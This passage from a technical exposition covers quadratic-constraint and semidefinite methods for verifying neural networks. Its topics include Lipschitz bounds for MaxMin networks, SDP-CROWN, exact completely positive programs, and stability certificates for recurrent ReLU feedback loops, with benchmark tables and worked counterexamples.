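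(dw₁ − dv₁)² ≤ ⅔[(dv₁ − dv₂)² + (dv₁ − dv₃)² + (dv₂ − dv₃)²].

The left side is at most the squared distance between two of the numbers dvᵢ. The bracket is at least 1.5 times that squared distance, with equality when the third number is halfway between those two. For the false pair, the left side is 16 and the right side is 12.

The set is also incomplete for two MaxMin groups, because it contains no constraint between them. Let dg₁ and dg₂ be the changes in the two input differences, and dk₁ and dk₂ the changes in the output gaps. The strengthened constraint between two ReLU neurons from the Lipschitz analysis becomes

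(dg₁ − dg₂)² + (dg₁ + dk₁)(dg₂ + dk₂) ≥ 0.

The published constraints can't replace this one. This follows from applying the same change of variables to the two hypothetical sets of differences that revealed LipSDP's weakness for ReLU.

### The measured bounds

For ordinary feedforward networks, Pauli, Havens and colleagues simplify the computation by keeping only σ² − ω² among the three sum expressions. This can change the solution, although they state that it doesn't and saw no loss of accuracy in their tests. Suppose the inputs to two MaxMin groups are (x, x) and (−x, −x), and the network adds up all four outputs. The result is always 0, but the simplified constraints depend only on squared lengths and squared sums, so they also permit both groups to output (x, x). The network's output would then be 4x, so the simplified constraints can't prove any bound below 4. Keeping all three expressions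 gives −(ω − σ)² ≥ 0 for each group, which proves that the output never changes.

In residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input, they did find that simplifying the set worsened the bound. For a five-layer network with 32 units per layer, the bound rose from 29.75 to 33.04. They also found that they could drop either σω − ω² or σω − σ² without any effect, but not both. This is because σ² − ω² is the difference of these two expressions, so any two of the three generate the third.

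Their main comparison used MaxMin networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The table shows some of the results for networks trained to resist small changes to the image.

| Layers | Units per layer | Largest sampled gradient | Sum-preservation constraints | ReLU rewriting | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 2 | 32 | 34.64 | 38.55 | 40.28 | 42.46 |
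| 5 | 32 | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 |
| 8 | 32 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 18 | 32 | 267.32 | 17,432 | no result | 73,405 |

The ReLU rewriting gave a worse bound than multiplying the norms of the weight matrices in three of the four networks for which it had a result. It was also slow on larger networks, taking 1,426 seconds on one with eight layers of 64 units, compared with 116 seconds for the new constraints.

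By the same argument as for ReLU, the bound from the complete incremental set equals the largest norm over all patterns in which each group either keeps or swaps its entries. Pauli, Havens and colleagues computed this norm for the two smallest networks by listing the patterns, and found 22.02 for 16 units and 37.75 for 32. The complete set would therefore lower their bounds for these networks by only 2 to 3 percent. Listing the patterns took 4.5 and 82 seconds, compared with 54 and 86 seconds for the semidefinite programs, but a network with 64 units has 2³² patterns.

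When they measured input changes by the largest change in any single pixel, the ReLU rewriting instead gave the lower bounds for two-layer networks, 870.8 against 885.89 with 64 units and 1,033.1 against 1,058.8 with 128. The full sum-preservation set should never give a higher bound than the rewriting, because it is complete for each MaxMin group separately and the rewriting adds no constraints between groups. The dropped expressions are a likely cause of the higher bounds.

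In the deeper networks, the upper bounds far exceed the sampled lower bounds, by a factor of 65 for the 18-layer network. Listing the patterns is impossible at that size, so the data don't show how much of the gap a complete set would close.

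## Verifying a network with biases over a bounded set of inputs

A typical safety claim is that an output stays below 3 whenever the inputs lie within 0.1 of a given point. A quadratic form in v and w has only degree-two terms, so it can't include the numbers 3 and 0.1, or biases, unless we add a coordinate that always equals 1. A quadratic form in (1, v, w) can represent any polynomial of degree at most two in v and w.

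### The constant coordinate

With the constant coordinate, every part of a safety question can be written in quadratic form. A bias is a multiple of that coordinate. A ball of radius ρ around x̂ becomes ρ² − |x − x̂|² ≥ 0, and an interval from l to u becomes (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. The claim that cᵀf(x) is at most d becomes d − cᵀf(x) ≥ 0.

Consider one ReLU neuron with −1 ≤ v ≤ 1. Its output is at most (v + 1)/2, because that line joins the two ends of the graph. The proof is

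(v + 1)/2 − w = (½ − w + v/2)² + ¼(1 − v²) + w(v − w).

The right side contains a square, a multiple of the interval constraint and the complementarity term.

A multiplier M is valid on a region if (1, v, w)ᵀM(1, v, w) ≥ 0 for every v in that region, and the complete set on the region contains all such multipliers. The cone-by-cone test for piecewise-linear activations also works here, with (1, v) in place of v. If w = Av + b on a bounded piece with flat sides and vertices r₁, …, rₘ, the form becomes (1, v)ᵀN(1, v) for some matrix N. The vectors (1, r₁), …, (1, rₘ) generate the cone of all nonnegative multiples of (1, v) with v in the piece. M is valid on the piece exactly when RᵀNR is copositive, where R has these vectors as its columns. For an unbounded piece, R also includes the unbounded directions as columns, with 0 in place of the 1.

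For the constraint (v + 1)/2 − w ≥ 0, the "off" piece has vertices −1 and 0, and its matrix has rows (0, ¼) and (¼, ½). The "on" piece has vertices 0 and 1, and its matrix has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, 0). No entry is negative, so the constraint passes. If we extend the region to v = 2, the left side equals 3/2 − 2 = −½ at the new vertex, and the constraint fails.

### Saturation

A motor or valve can deliver only a limited force. Engineers model this limit with the saturation function, which returns its input v when v is between −1 and 1, 1 when v is larger, and −1 when v is smaller.

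Without the constant 1, a quadratic form in only the input v and output w of one saturation neuron equals v²(a + 2bδ + cδ²), where δ = w/v takes every value in (0, 1]. A valid constraint must therefore keep a + 2bδ + cδ² nonnegative for all these values, and by continuity at δ = 0 too. Every function whose graph lies between the lines w = 0 and w = v also satisfies this constraint. This includes the identity, whose output is unbounded, so these constraints cannot prove that the neuron's output never exceeds 1.

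With the constant, each neuron has three pieces, and three constraints describe them exactly.

| Constraint | v ≤ −1 | −1 ≤ v ≤ 1 | v ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − w² ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 − v² | 0 |
| (1 + w)(v − w) ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 | 2(v − 1) |
| (1 − w)(w − v) ≥ 0 | −2(v + 1) | 0 | 0 |

The top row keeps w between −1 and 1. If w lies strictly between these limits, the other two rows require v ≥ w and w ≥ v, so w = v. If w = 1, the middle row requires v ≥ 1, and if w = −1, the bottom row requires v ≤ −1.

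These three constraints and squares also generate the whole complete set for one neuron, as the following argument, worked out here, shows. Let r = v − w, and write a valid quadratic expression as α(w) + rβ(w) + δr², where α is quadratic, β is linear and δ is now a number. The three pieces require that α ≥ 0 on [−1, 1], δ ≥ 0, β(1) ≥ −2√(δα(1)) and β(−1) ≤ 2√(δα(−1)). Choose the linear function ℓ with ℓ(1) = −√α(1) and ℓ(−1) = √α(−1). Then α − ℓ² vanishes at both ends, so it equals k(1 − w²) for some k. Since ℓ is zero somewhere in the interval, where α is nonnegative, k ≥ 0. (If ℓ is zero only at an endpoint, we can add a small constant to α and let it shrink to zero.) The linear function m = β − 2√δ ℓ satisfies m(1) ≥ 0 and m(−1) ≤ 0, and the expression equals

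(ℓ(w) + √δ r)² + k(1 − w²) + ½m(1)(1 + w)(v − w) + ½|m(−1)|(1 − w)(w − v).

A layer of n saturation neurons has 3ⁿ pieces, and constraints between neurons matter there as they do for ReLU.

### The exact problem in matrix form

The completely positive program by Brown and colleagues includes the constant coordinate. Their exactness theorem assumes a feedforward ReLU network, a bounded input set described by linear inequalities, and a linear claim about the output. It doesn't cover a ball of inputs, because a ball has a curved boundary.

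Let y be the vector of the positive and negative parts, p and q, of all signals and the slack in each input inequality. Its entries are all nonnegative. The program's variables are y and a matrix Y of products of y's entries, which must satisfy the following conditions.

1. Every linear equation aᵀy = b, whether it comes from the weights or the input set, holds as written and also in the squared form aᵀYa = b².
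2. The entry of Y for each product pᵢqᵢ is zero.
3. The matrix with rows (1, yᵀ) and (y, Y) is completely positive.

The program minimizes the output expression that the engineer wants to bound. According to the theorem, this minimum equals the network's true minimum.

The proof splits the completely positive matrix into terms built from nonnegative vectors (ξₖ, yₖ). The corner entry gives Σξₖ² = 1. Each linear equation aᵀy = b and its squared version give Σξₖaᵀyₖ = b and Σ(aᵀyₖ)² = b², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality, which forces aᵀyₖ = bξₖ for every k. When ξₖ > 0, the vector yₖ/ξₖ therefore satisfies the network's equations, the input constraints and complementarity, so it describes a real run of the network. A nonzero term with ξₖ = 0 would let signals grow without limit, which is impossible when the input set is bounded. So y is a weighted average of real runs,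 and a linear objective can't be lower at y than at the lowest of those runs.

The dual of this program optimizes over the complete set. It maximizes d subject to the output expression minus d being equal to a copositive form in (1, y) plus multiples of the linear equations, the squared equations and the products pᵢqᵢ. Because the input set is bounded, the two optimal values are equal. The structure is the same as without the constant.

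### Earlier semidefinite verifiers as relaxations

The exact program is intractable in general, but Brown and colleagues use it to classify earlier semidefinite verifiers. These verifiers all keep complementarity and require p and q to be nonnegative, but they differ in which products of two neurons' signals they require to be nonnegative.

| Verifier | Sign conditions between neurons | Condition on the matrix |
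|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018 | none | positive semidefinite |
| Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019 | pᵢqⱼ + pⱼqᵢ ≥ 0 | positive semidefinite |
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2020 | none | positive semidefinite, with a solver that needs less memory |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020 | none | a simpler condition that suits linear programs but gives looser bounds |
| Relaxation by Brown and colleagues | every product | positive semidefinite |

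The 2022 paper's classification differs from this table in two ways. First, it attributes the separate constraints pᵢqⱼ ≥ 0 and pⱼqᵢ ≥ 0 to the 2019 verifier. These are equivalent to the sum for a real run, but stronger in a relaxed matrix. Second, it lists the squared network equations as missing from both the 2018 and 2019 verifiers, although both substitute Wx + b for v throughout, which enforces those equations automatically. Testing the rewritten versions would therefore overstate how loose the originals are.

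Brown and colleagues tested their relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and it was often exact. When they removed the sign conditions on products, the relative error was at least 243 and reached 51,000. Removing the squared network equations gave errors between 63 and 40,000.

They also found an exact solution of rank four. Its four terms corresponded to the four corners of a square input set, and every corner was a worst case. A bound can therefore be exact even if the matrix has rank greater than one, so an engineer who finds a higher rank should look for a nonnegative factorization before concluding that the bound is loose.

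### Inputs in a ball

A small example shows how loose neuron-by-neuron bounds can be when the inputs lie in a ball. Let v be any n-dimensional vector of length at most 1, and let w = Φ(v). The problem is to find the largest possible value of Σᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ/2).

Write sᵢ = wᵢ − vᵢ/2. Complementarity gives sᵢ² = vᵢ²/4, so the vector s has length at most ½, and its entries add up to at most √n/2. The input with every vᵢ = 1/√n reaches this value. As a certificate for the solver, the argument reads

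√n/2 − Σsᵢ = √n Σ(sᵢ − 1/(2√n))² + (√n/4)(1 − |v|²) + √n Σwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ).

The proof needs no constraint between neurons. The single constraint on the ball supplies the coupling.

A linear method first computes a range for each neuron, here −1 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1, and then uses wᵢ ≤ (vᵢ + 1)/2. This bounds each sᵢ by ½ and their sum by n/2. For 100 neurons, the bound is 50, although the true maximum is 5. No other convex description that treats each neuron separately can give a tighter bound, because every such description must allow wᵢ = ½ at vᵢ = 0.

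Branching tightens the bound slowly. After the algorithm fixes the signs of k of the n neurons, the same linear bounds give √k/2 + (n − k)/2 in every branch. Fixing 20 of the 100 neurons creates more than a million branches, each with a bound of about 42.

Bounding each neuron separately can also give inexact output ranges on boxes. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU below by w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v, and above by the line that joins the ends of its graph. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), this relaxation gives an inexact output range on some box. For example, the usual network computes y + Φ(x − y), and on the unit square the relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2, although the maximum is 1.

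### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the calculation for the ball to α-CROWN, a fast method that bounds a network between linear functions of its input and adjusts their slopes by gradient steps. For one layer, such a bound has the form cᵀΦ(v) ≥ gᵀv + h. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope vector g but computes a better offset h for a ball of radius ρ around x̂.

A short derivation of the formula starts from the ball constraint. For any λ > 0, adding (λ/2)(|v − x̂|² − ρ²) to cᵀw − gᵀv can only lower it, since the added term is at most zero in the ball. The sum then splits into one expression per neuron. Each neuron has either qᵢ = 0 or pᵢ = 0, so we only need to minimize

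(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ)pᵢ + λpᵢ²/2 or (gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ)qᵢ + λqᵢ²/2

over nonnegative numbers. The smaller minimum is −φᵢ²/(2λ), where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ and 0. Adding up the neurons gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − |x̂|²) + |φ|²/λ].

With x̂ = 0, ρ = 1, every cᵢ = −1 and every gᵢ = −½, the best λ is √n/2 and h = −√n/2, which is the bound from the example. Chiu and colleagues prove that their offset is the best possible for any g when the ball is centered at zero, and at most √n times tighter than the usual one. Their method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a standard semidefinite verifier needs about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons.

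Verified accuracy is the percentage of 200 test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no small change alters the label. Attacks give an upper limit on this percentage. The branch-and-bound column shows the best of three variants for each network.

| Network | Limit from attacks | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
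| MNIST, MLP | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 41% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47% | 42.5% | 24.5% | 36% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the largest network, which has about 65,000 neurons. A full semidefinite verifier reached 53% on the small MLP, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

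Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which explains why multiplying the layer norms works so well. The comparison also covers only balls. For a box, the linear method doesn't have to enlarge the input set first, so it avoids this loss.

### When a semidefinite verifier is exact

In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study when the 2019 verifier, DeepSDP, gives exact output bounds. For a single neuron Φ(x + b) with x in an interval, they prove that the bounds are exact if the midpoint of the interval is at least −b. This means the neuron is on, or exactly at its switching point, when x is at the midpoint. They extend the result to layers with a box of inputs and a diagonal weight matrix, where each neuron has its own input.

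When this condition fails, the bound can be loose. If the neuron's input v ranges from −1.75 to 0.25, its output w is at most 0.25, but the relaxation allows ⅓. Multiplying w ≥ 0 by 0.25 − v ≥ 0 and using complementarity gives 0.25w − w² ≥ 0, which restores the exact bound. The 2018 verifier already included constraints of this type.

The paper also states that DeepSDP is exact for any single layer whose inputs lie in a ball, if the optimization problems have solutions and a boundedness condition holds. A counterexample with three neurons, worked out here, shows that this claim is too strong. The inputs lie in the unit disc, the three weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and there are no biases. The true maximum of the sum of the outputs, w₁ + w₂ + w₃, is 1.

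In the relaxed problem, every signal is a vector instead of a number, and products become inner products. The constant is a unit vector e. Let the two inputs be perpendicular vectors of length 1/√2, both perpendicular to e. Each vᵢ then has length 1/√2, and we can set

wᵢ = vᵢ/2 + e/(2√2).

The inner products wᵢ·wᵢ and wᵢ·vᵢ both equal ¼, so complementarity holds. Both linear constraints hold because e·wᵢ = 1/(2√2) and e·vᵢ = 0. The squared lengths of the inputs sum to 1, as the disc requires, yet the outputs sum to 3/(2√2) ≈ 1.061. The slope constraints between neurons also hold, so including them does not rule out these vectors. The published proof projects all vectors onto the line through e but keeps fixed some coefficients that depend on those vectors.

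In this example, the complete set and one multiplier for the disc are enough to prove every bound above 1, by the same argument as for the no-loss theorem. Each sign pattern gives a 4 × 4 matrix, with one row for the constant and one for each of the three neurons. The standard relaxation of copositivity is exact for matrices of that size.

### Smooth activation functions

For curved functions such as tanh, the sampling method in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* uses three steps to build a short list of valid constraints for a chosen interval.

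1. A convex program fits a quadratic expression that is positive at sample points on the graph and negative at chosen points off it.
2. Polynomials approximate tanh on subintervals, with a proven bound on the error.
3. A sum-of-squares proof shows that the expression is nonnegative throughout a band around the polynomials, which contains the true graph.

For inputs between −20 and 20, this produced eight constraints, and the paper adds a ninth, 1 − w² ≥ 0. Its experiments covered 27 network designs, with 100 random networks each. Replacing the nine constraints with the two generic ones, w(v − w) ≥ 0 and 1 − w² ≥ 0, widened the output intervals by 39% to 95% on average, depending on the design. The intervals from α-CROWN ranged from 24.5% narrower than those from the nine constraints, on a deep network with narrow layers, to 26.6% wider. On the largest design, the nine-constraint method took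 378 seconds per network and α-CROWN took about 22. For saturation, the same procedure produced five constraints for inputs between −5 and 5, although the three constraints derived above already determine the graph of a single neuron.

### Comparison with branch and bound

The same paper includes a direct comparison on ReLU networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The paper applies relaxed constraints from the complete set to blocks of at most ten neurons.

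| Method | Average width of the first output's interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on single neurons | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Blocks added | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| Blocks and tighter ranges for each layer | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the time to compute the ranges |
| α-CROWN without branching | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |

The semidefinite bounds are much tighter, but a competition rewards solving many problems within a time limit. Ladner and colleagues allow six hours per benchmark in the 2026 competition. A benchmark with 100 problems therefore leaves 216 seconds for each, less than the 239 seconds needed to compute a single bound with blocks. A verifier gets no points for a problem if it times out, and one that finds no counterexamples can score only on true properties.

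The winner, α,β-CROWN, finished ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Its developers list linear bounds, branch and bound, cutting planes (extra linear inequalities that tighten the bounds), and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, but no semidefinite programs.

The competition is less informative about the questions for which quadratic constraints are strongest. Its original specification language could not express properties that involve evaluating the same network more than once, such as Lipschitz bounds. The version introduced in 2026 supports multiple network declarations and nonlinear operations, so future benchmarks may include these properties and ball-shaped input sets.

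The two approaches also work together. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* reports that α-CROWN's output intervals on ACAS Xu became about 33% narrower when it used the paper's semidefinite neuron ranges. An engineer can compute these ranges once before branching and reuse them in every branch, because each branch covers only part of the original input set.

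## Certifying recurrent networks and feedback loops

In a feedback loop, each output affects the next input, so a proof of stability must cover an unlimited number of steps. A storage function reduces the problem to one step. The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the loop's state and P is positive semidefinite. If V falls at every step from every state, the loop comes to rest.

### One inequality for stability and gain

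The loop consists of a linear system and a repeated ReLU that feed each other. At time step k,

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁w(k) + B₂d(k)

v(k) = C₁x(k) + D₁₁w(k) + D₁₂d(k)

e(k) = C₂x(k) + D₂₁w(k) + D₂₂d(k)

w(k) = Φ(v(k)).

Here d is an outside disturbance and e is the output of interest. The state x is the memory that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next, or the state of the machine when a neural network controls one. If D₁₁ is not zero, some neuron inputs depend on neuron outputs at the same moment. The loop must then be well-posed, meaning that these equations have exactly one solution for every x and d.

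Theorem 6 of Vahedi Noori and colleagues combines the storage function with a multiplier M from the complete set. Write x⁺ for the next state. The theorem requires a P, an M and a number γ > 0 for which

V(x⁺) − V(x) + |e|² − γ²|d|² + (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) < 0

for every nonzero (x, w, d), with x⁺, v and e given by the linear equations. A well-posed loop is then stable, and its gain from d to e is less than γ. The vector w is free in this inequality, so the ReLU enters only through M. The left side is a quadratic form whose matrix depends linearly on P, M and γ², so a convex solver can search for all three together and make γ as small as possible.

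The proof has four steps.

1. Because the inequality is strict, it still holds if we replace P by P + εI and add ε(|x|² + |w|² + |d|²) to the left side, for some small ε > 0.
2. In the real loop w = Φ(v), so the term with M is nonnegative and we can drop it. This leaves V(x⁺) − V(x) + |e|² ≤ (γ² − ε)|d|² − ε|x|².
3. Without a disturbance, V falls by at least ε|x|² at every step. V can't become negative, so the sum of |x|² over all time is finite, and x must approach zero.
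4. If the loop starts at x = 0, we add up the inequality over time. The changes in V add up to its final value, which is nonnegative, so the sum of |e|² is at most (γ² − ε) times the sum of |d|².

A loop with one neuron shows the calculation. Let x(k+1) = ½Φ(x(k)) + d(k) and e = x. With V = 2x², γ = 2 and the valid constraint x² − w² ≥ 0, the left side is

2(½w + d)² − 2x² + x² − 4d² + (x² − w²) = −½(w − 2d)².

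This is never positive, and small changes to the weights make it strictly negative for any γ > 2. The true gain is 2, since a constant disturbance of 1 drives the state toward 2.

### The four-neuron example

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the theorem on a loop with four states and four neurons. A scaling factor α multiplies the effect of the neuron outputs on the rest of the loop. At α = 0 the neurons have no effect, and the gain is 39.8. As α grows, the provable gain bound rises until the solver can no longer prove stability.

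| Description of the constraints | Largest α with a stability proof | Time for 20 gain bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity plus relaxed copositive forms | about 0.699 | 17.5 s |
| Sign patterns, relaxed | about 1.1016 | 22.1 s |

With exact copositivity, both descriptions give the same set of multipliers, so the gap comes from the relaxation. The relaxation is exact for the sixteen 4 × 4 matrices in the sign-pattern description but not for the single 8 × 8 matrix in the other. The positive semidefinite part of the relaxed 8 × 8 matrix adds nothing to a proof, so this smaller computation proves no more than nonnegative coefficients and complementarity would.

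By the no-loss theorem, a suitable multiplier exists whenever V falls at every step. The sign-pattern computation covers the complete set here, so 1.1016 is the limit on α for this loop, up to solver accuracy. For larger α, no quadratic storage function falls at every step, so further constraints on the four neurons could not help.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues built the example from a benchmark loop with a single ReLU by treating four time steps as one, so the four neurons are the same neuron at four successive steps. This is why, in the matrix D₁₁, each output affects the inputs one, two and three steps later with strengths −α, −0.85α and 0.22α, and affects no earlier input. The limit of 1.1016 therefore applies to quadratic functions of the state that decrease over every block of four original steps.

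The loop may still be stable above this limit. Proving it unstable requires a starting state from which it does not settle. Nishinaka and colleagues look for such states in continuous-time ReLU loops by solving the dual of the stability problem. If the dual matrix has rank one, its factor gives a starting state that moves outward along a fixed ray or stays where it is. In one loop with two states and five neurons, the state grows exponentially from (−0.63, −0.78) at a rate of about 0.10. For another loop, they needed the third level of a hierarchy of larger dual problems to get a rank-one matrix. Because the method looks only for motion along a ray, it can't detect instability in a loop whose state spirals outward.

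### What one time step leaves out

The unstable two-state loop settles to rest from (1, 1), but its state grows from the nearly opposite point (−0.63, −0.78). Multiplying a starting state by a positive number multiplies the whole trajectory by that number, so stability near rest implies stability everywhere for these loops, as Nishinaka and colleagues prove. This scaling rule does not relate the trajectories from x and −x, but a quadratic storage function still assigns both points the same value.

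The following loop, worked out here, shows what this can cost:

x(k+1) = −¼x(k) − (7/4)Φ(x(k)).

The loop multiplies a positive state by −2 and a negative state by −¼. The state's sign alternates, so every two steps multiply the state by ½, and the loop is stable. However, V = px² quadruples when the state goes from 1 to −2, so no quadratic storage function falls at every step.

The complete set can't help because it also permits the flipped ReLU, and the choice between the two can change at each time step. If we use ReLU when x is positive and the flipped ReLU when x is negative, the state goes from 1 to −2 to 4 and keeps doubling in size. Any proof that combines a quadratic storage function with constraints on one time step would also have to cover this unstable loop.

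One remedy is a storage function that treats the two signs differently. In this example, we can take V = 8x² for positive x and V = x² for negative x, and V then halves at every step. This function equals 8w² + (w − x)², so it is quadratic in the state and the neuron output together. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) lists this type among the classes that existing methods search, along with polynomials and piecewise quadratic functions on a chosen partition. It also cites a method that uses a one-layer ReLU network as the storage function, but that method becomes intractable with many neurons.

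A second remedy relates the neuron outputs at different times. In the unstable loop that switches between the two functions, w is positive at one step and negative at the next. The constraint w(k)w(k+1) ≥ 0 rules this out, but it cannot be written as a constraint on a single time step.

### Stacking several steps

In a May 2024 conference paper, Vahedi Noori and colleagues treat N consecutive time steps as one large step. The state stays the same size, and the linear equations give its value N steps later in terms of its present value and all the neuron outputs and disturbances in between. The neurons at those N steps form one larger repeated ReLU, so constraints between neurons now also relate different times.

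A proof for the stacked loop also holds for the original loop. The stacked signals contain the same numbers as the original signals, so the gain is the same. Within a block, the state can't exceed a fixed multiple of its size at the start of the block, so if the states at the starts of the blocks approach zero, all the other states do too.

For the one-neuron loop above, two steps are enough. Let q = w − x, let the indices 0, 1 and 2 mark successive times, and let s = w₁ − ¼q₀. The linear equations give x₂ = ½x₀ − (7/4)s. They also give

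−s² = 2w₀w₁ + ¼q₀q₁ − ½w₀q₀ − w₁q₁.

For ReLU, the first two terms on the right are nonnegative and the last two are zero, so s = 0. Then x₂ = ½x₀, so V = x² falls by three quarters every two steps. Both useful products, w₀w₁ and q₀q₁, relate one time step to the next.

Stacking more steps doesn't always help. Three steps take this loop from 1 to −1, where V has the same value, so stacking three steps proves nothing, but stacking four works again.

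The conference paper also bounds the gain of an example system with four states and two neurons. Stacking six steps lowered the bound from 7.556 to 3.128. With constraints that hold for every slope-restricted function, the bound fell from 34.379 to 4.263. The longest computation took 1.25 seconds.

### A benchmark with one ReLU

For stability, Vahedi Noori and colleagues used a benchmark loop with a single neuron, whose input satisfies

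v(k+2) = ½v(k+1) − α(2w(k+1) + 0.92w(k)).

The goal is to find the largest feedback scaling α for which the loop stays stable. If the activation function is the identity, the loop becomes unstable at α = 1.087, so no method that covers all slope-restricted functions can prove stability beyond that value.

With ReLU, the loop is stable for every α ≥ 0. The published comparisons don't mention this, but it can be shown directly. The outputs w are never negative, so the last term can only lower v. If v is positive, its next value is at most v/2. Once v is zero or negative, it stays that way and the neuron remains off. The last positive output may lower v once more, after which v halves at each step. In both cases v approaches zero, and so does the two-entry state. In simulations by Vahedi Noori and colleagues at α = 100, the loop also settled to rest from all 20 random starting states.

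The true stability margin is therefore infinite, and any finite margin in a table for this loop reflects the limits of a proof method. With a single step, the method proves stability only up to α ≈ 0.65, the same value as for slope-restricted functions. This is because the neuron is on in one half of the state space and off in the opposite half, so the loop follows a different linear rule in each. A quadratic storage function has the same value at x and −x, so if it decreases under one rule in one half, it also decreases under that rule in the other. It must therefore decrease under both rules everywhere, which would prove stability even if the loop switched between them arbitrarily.

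Stacking removes this restriction gradually. The provable margin is still 0.65 with two steps, but it rises to 4.3 with five, 33.5 with eight and 181.5 with twelve. Constraints for slope-restricted functions prove a margin of only 0.89 with twelve steps.

### Linking time steps with filters

The constraints relate time steps within a block, but not the last step of one block to the first step of the next. A filter avoids this limitation by storing the neuron inputs and outputs from the last N steps, so the proof can relate the current values to the stored ones at every step.

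Let r(k) contain the present and stored values. A dynamic integral quadratic constraint requires that

r(0)ᵀMr(0) + r(1)ᵀMr(1) + … + r(T)ᵀMr(T) ≥ 0

for every time T, with all stored values equal to zero at the start. The proof of Theorem 6 still works if we add up the inequality over time before dropping the terms with M. The storage function is now quadratic in the state and the stored values together. Since it can depend on past neuron outputs, it can treat opposite states differently.

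In November 2025, Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived such constraints for a single ReLU. The constraints extend the family with nonnegative coefficients to products across time, such as p(k)p(k−i), q(k)q(k−i) and p(k)q(k−i), where p = w and q = w − v as before. They hold at each time step, whereas the corresponding Zames–Falb constraints for general slope-restricted functions are guaranteed to hold only when summed over time. The ReLU family includes all of these Zames–Falb constraints as special cases.

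The table shows the largest α with a stability proof in the benchmark loop. N controls how many time steps the constraints link.

| Constraints | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, filter | 0.6504 | 1.4553 | 169.68 | 221.19 |
| ReLU, stacking | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 1.1734 | 2.2156 |
| Slope-restricted, filter | 0.6500 | 0.9094 | 0.9109 | 0.9109 |
| Slope-restricted, stacking | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.8072 | 0.8484 |

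The small differences at N = 1 are within the tolerance of the search for α. At N = 4, the ReLU filter proves stability for scalings about a hundred times larger than stacking does. The slope-restricted filter stays at 0.91. The jump from 1.5 to 170 doesn't predict the improvement for other loops, because this loop's true margin is infinite.

### Filters for several neurons

In March 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended the filters to the repeated ReLU, so the products can also relate different neurons at different times. The table shows upper bounds on the gain of their two-neuron example. Here N is the number of stored steps, and the comparison stacks N + 1 steps.

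| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, stacking | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope-restricted, filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope-restricted, stacking | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The filter's final bound of 1.136 exceeds the true gain by less than 14%. The loop's output e is the output of the first neuron, and a single disturbance of size 1 at that neuron's input produces e = 1 at once. Both neurons' inputs then become negative, so the neurons stay off and e is zero from then on. The true gain is therefore at least 1.

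With only two neurons and no stored steps, nonnegative coefficients and complementarity give as strong a bound as the complete set, so the starting value of 4.017 is the best bound that can be proved one step at a time with a quadratic function of the state. The entire improvement to 1.136 comes from relating different times and from the larger storage function.

At N = 3, the filter took 1.3 seconds and stacking took 0.8. Even the slope-restricted filter with one stored step gives a better bound (1.787) than the ReLU constraints with four stacked steps.

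Vahedi Noori and colleagues also show that storing more steps never worsens the best bound, whereas stacking can. They set the weight of the newly stored values in the storage function to zero, which leaves the required inequality non-strict. A small positive weight makes it strict.

Neither filter paper uses the complete set yet, but we can show that both could in principle. For n neurons and N stored steps, r(k) contains the inputs and outputs of n(N + 1) ReLU neurons. Every multiplier M in the complete set for that many neurons therefore satisfies r(k)ᵀMr(k) ≥ 0 at each step, and the stability proof applies without change.

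The obstacle is the size of the computation. With one stored step, the two-neuron loop involves four neurons, and the relaxed sign-pattern description is still exact. With three stored steps, it involves eight neurons, which require 256 matrices, and the description is no longer exact.

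## Choosing constraints for large networks and diagnosing a loose bound

A network with 100 layers of 100 neurons has 10,000 neurons, and no solver can search a complete set of that size. Tools for large networks therefore return to LipSDP's diagonal multipliers, with one nonnegative weight per neuron, and save further time by using the fact that each layer receives its inputs only from the layer before it. (For output bounds over a ball of inputs, SDP-CROWN is the corresponding large-scale tool.)

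### Working through the layers one at a time

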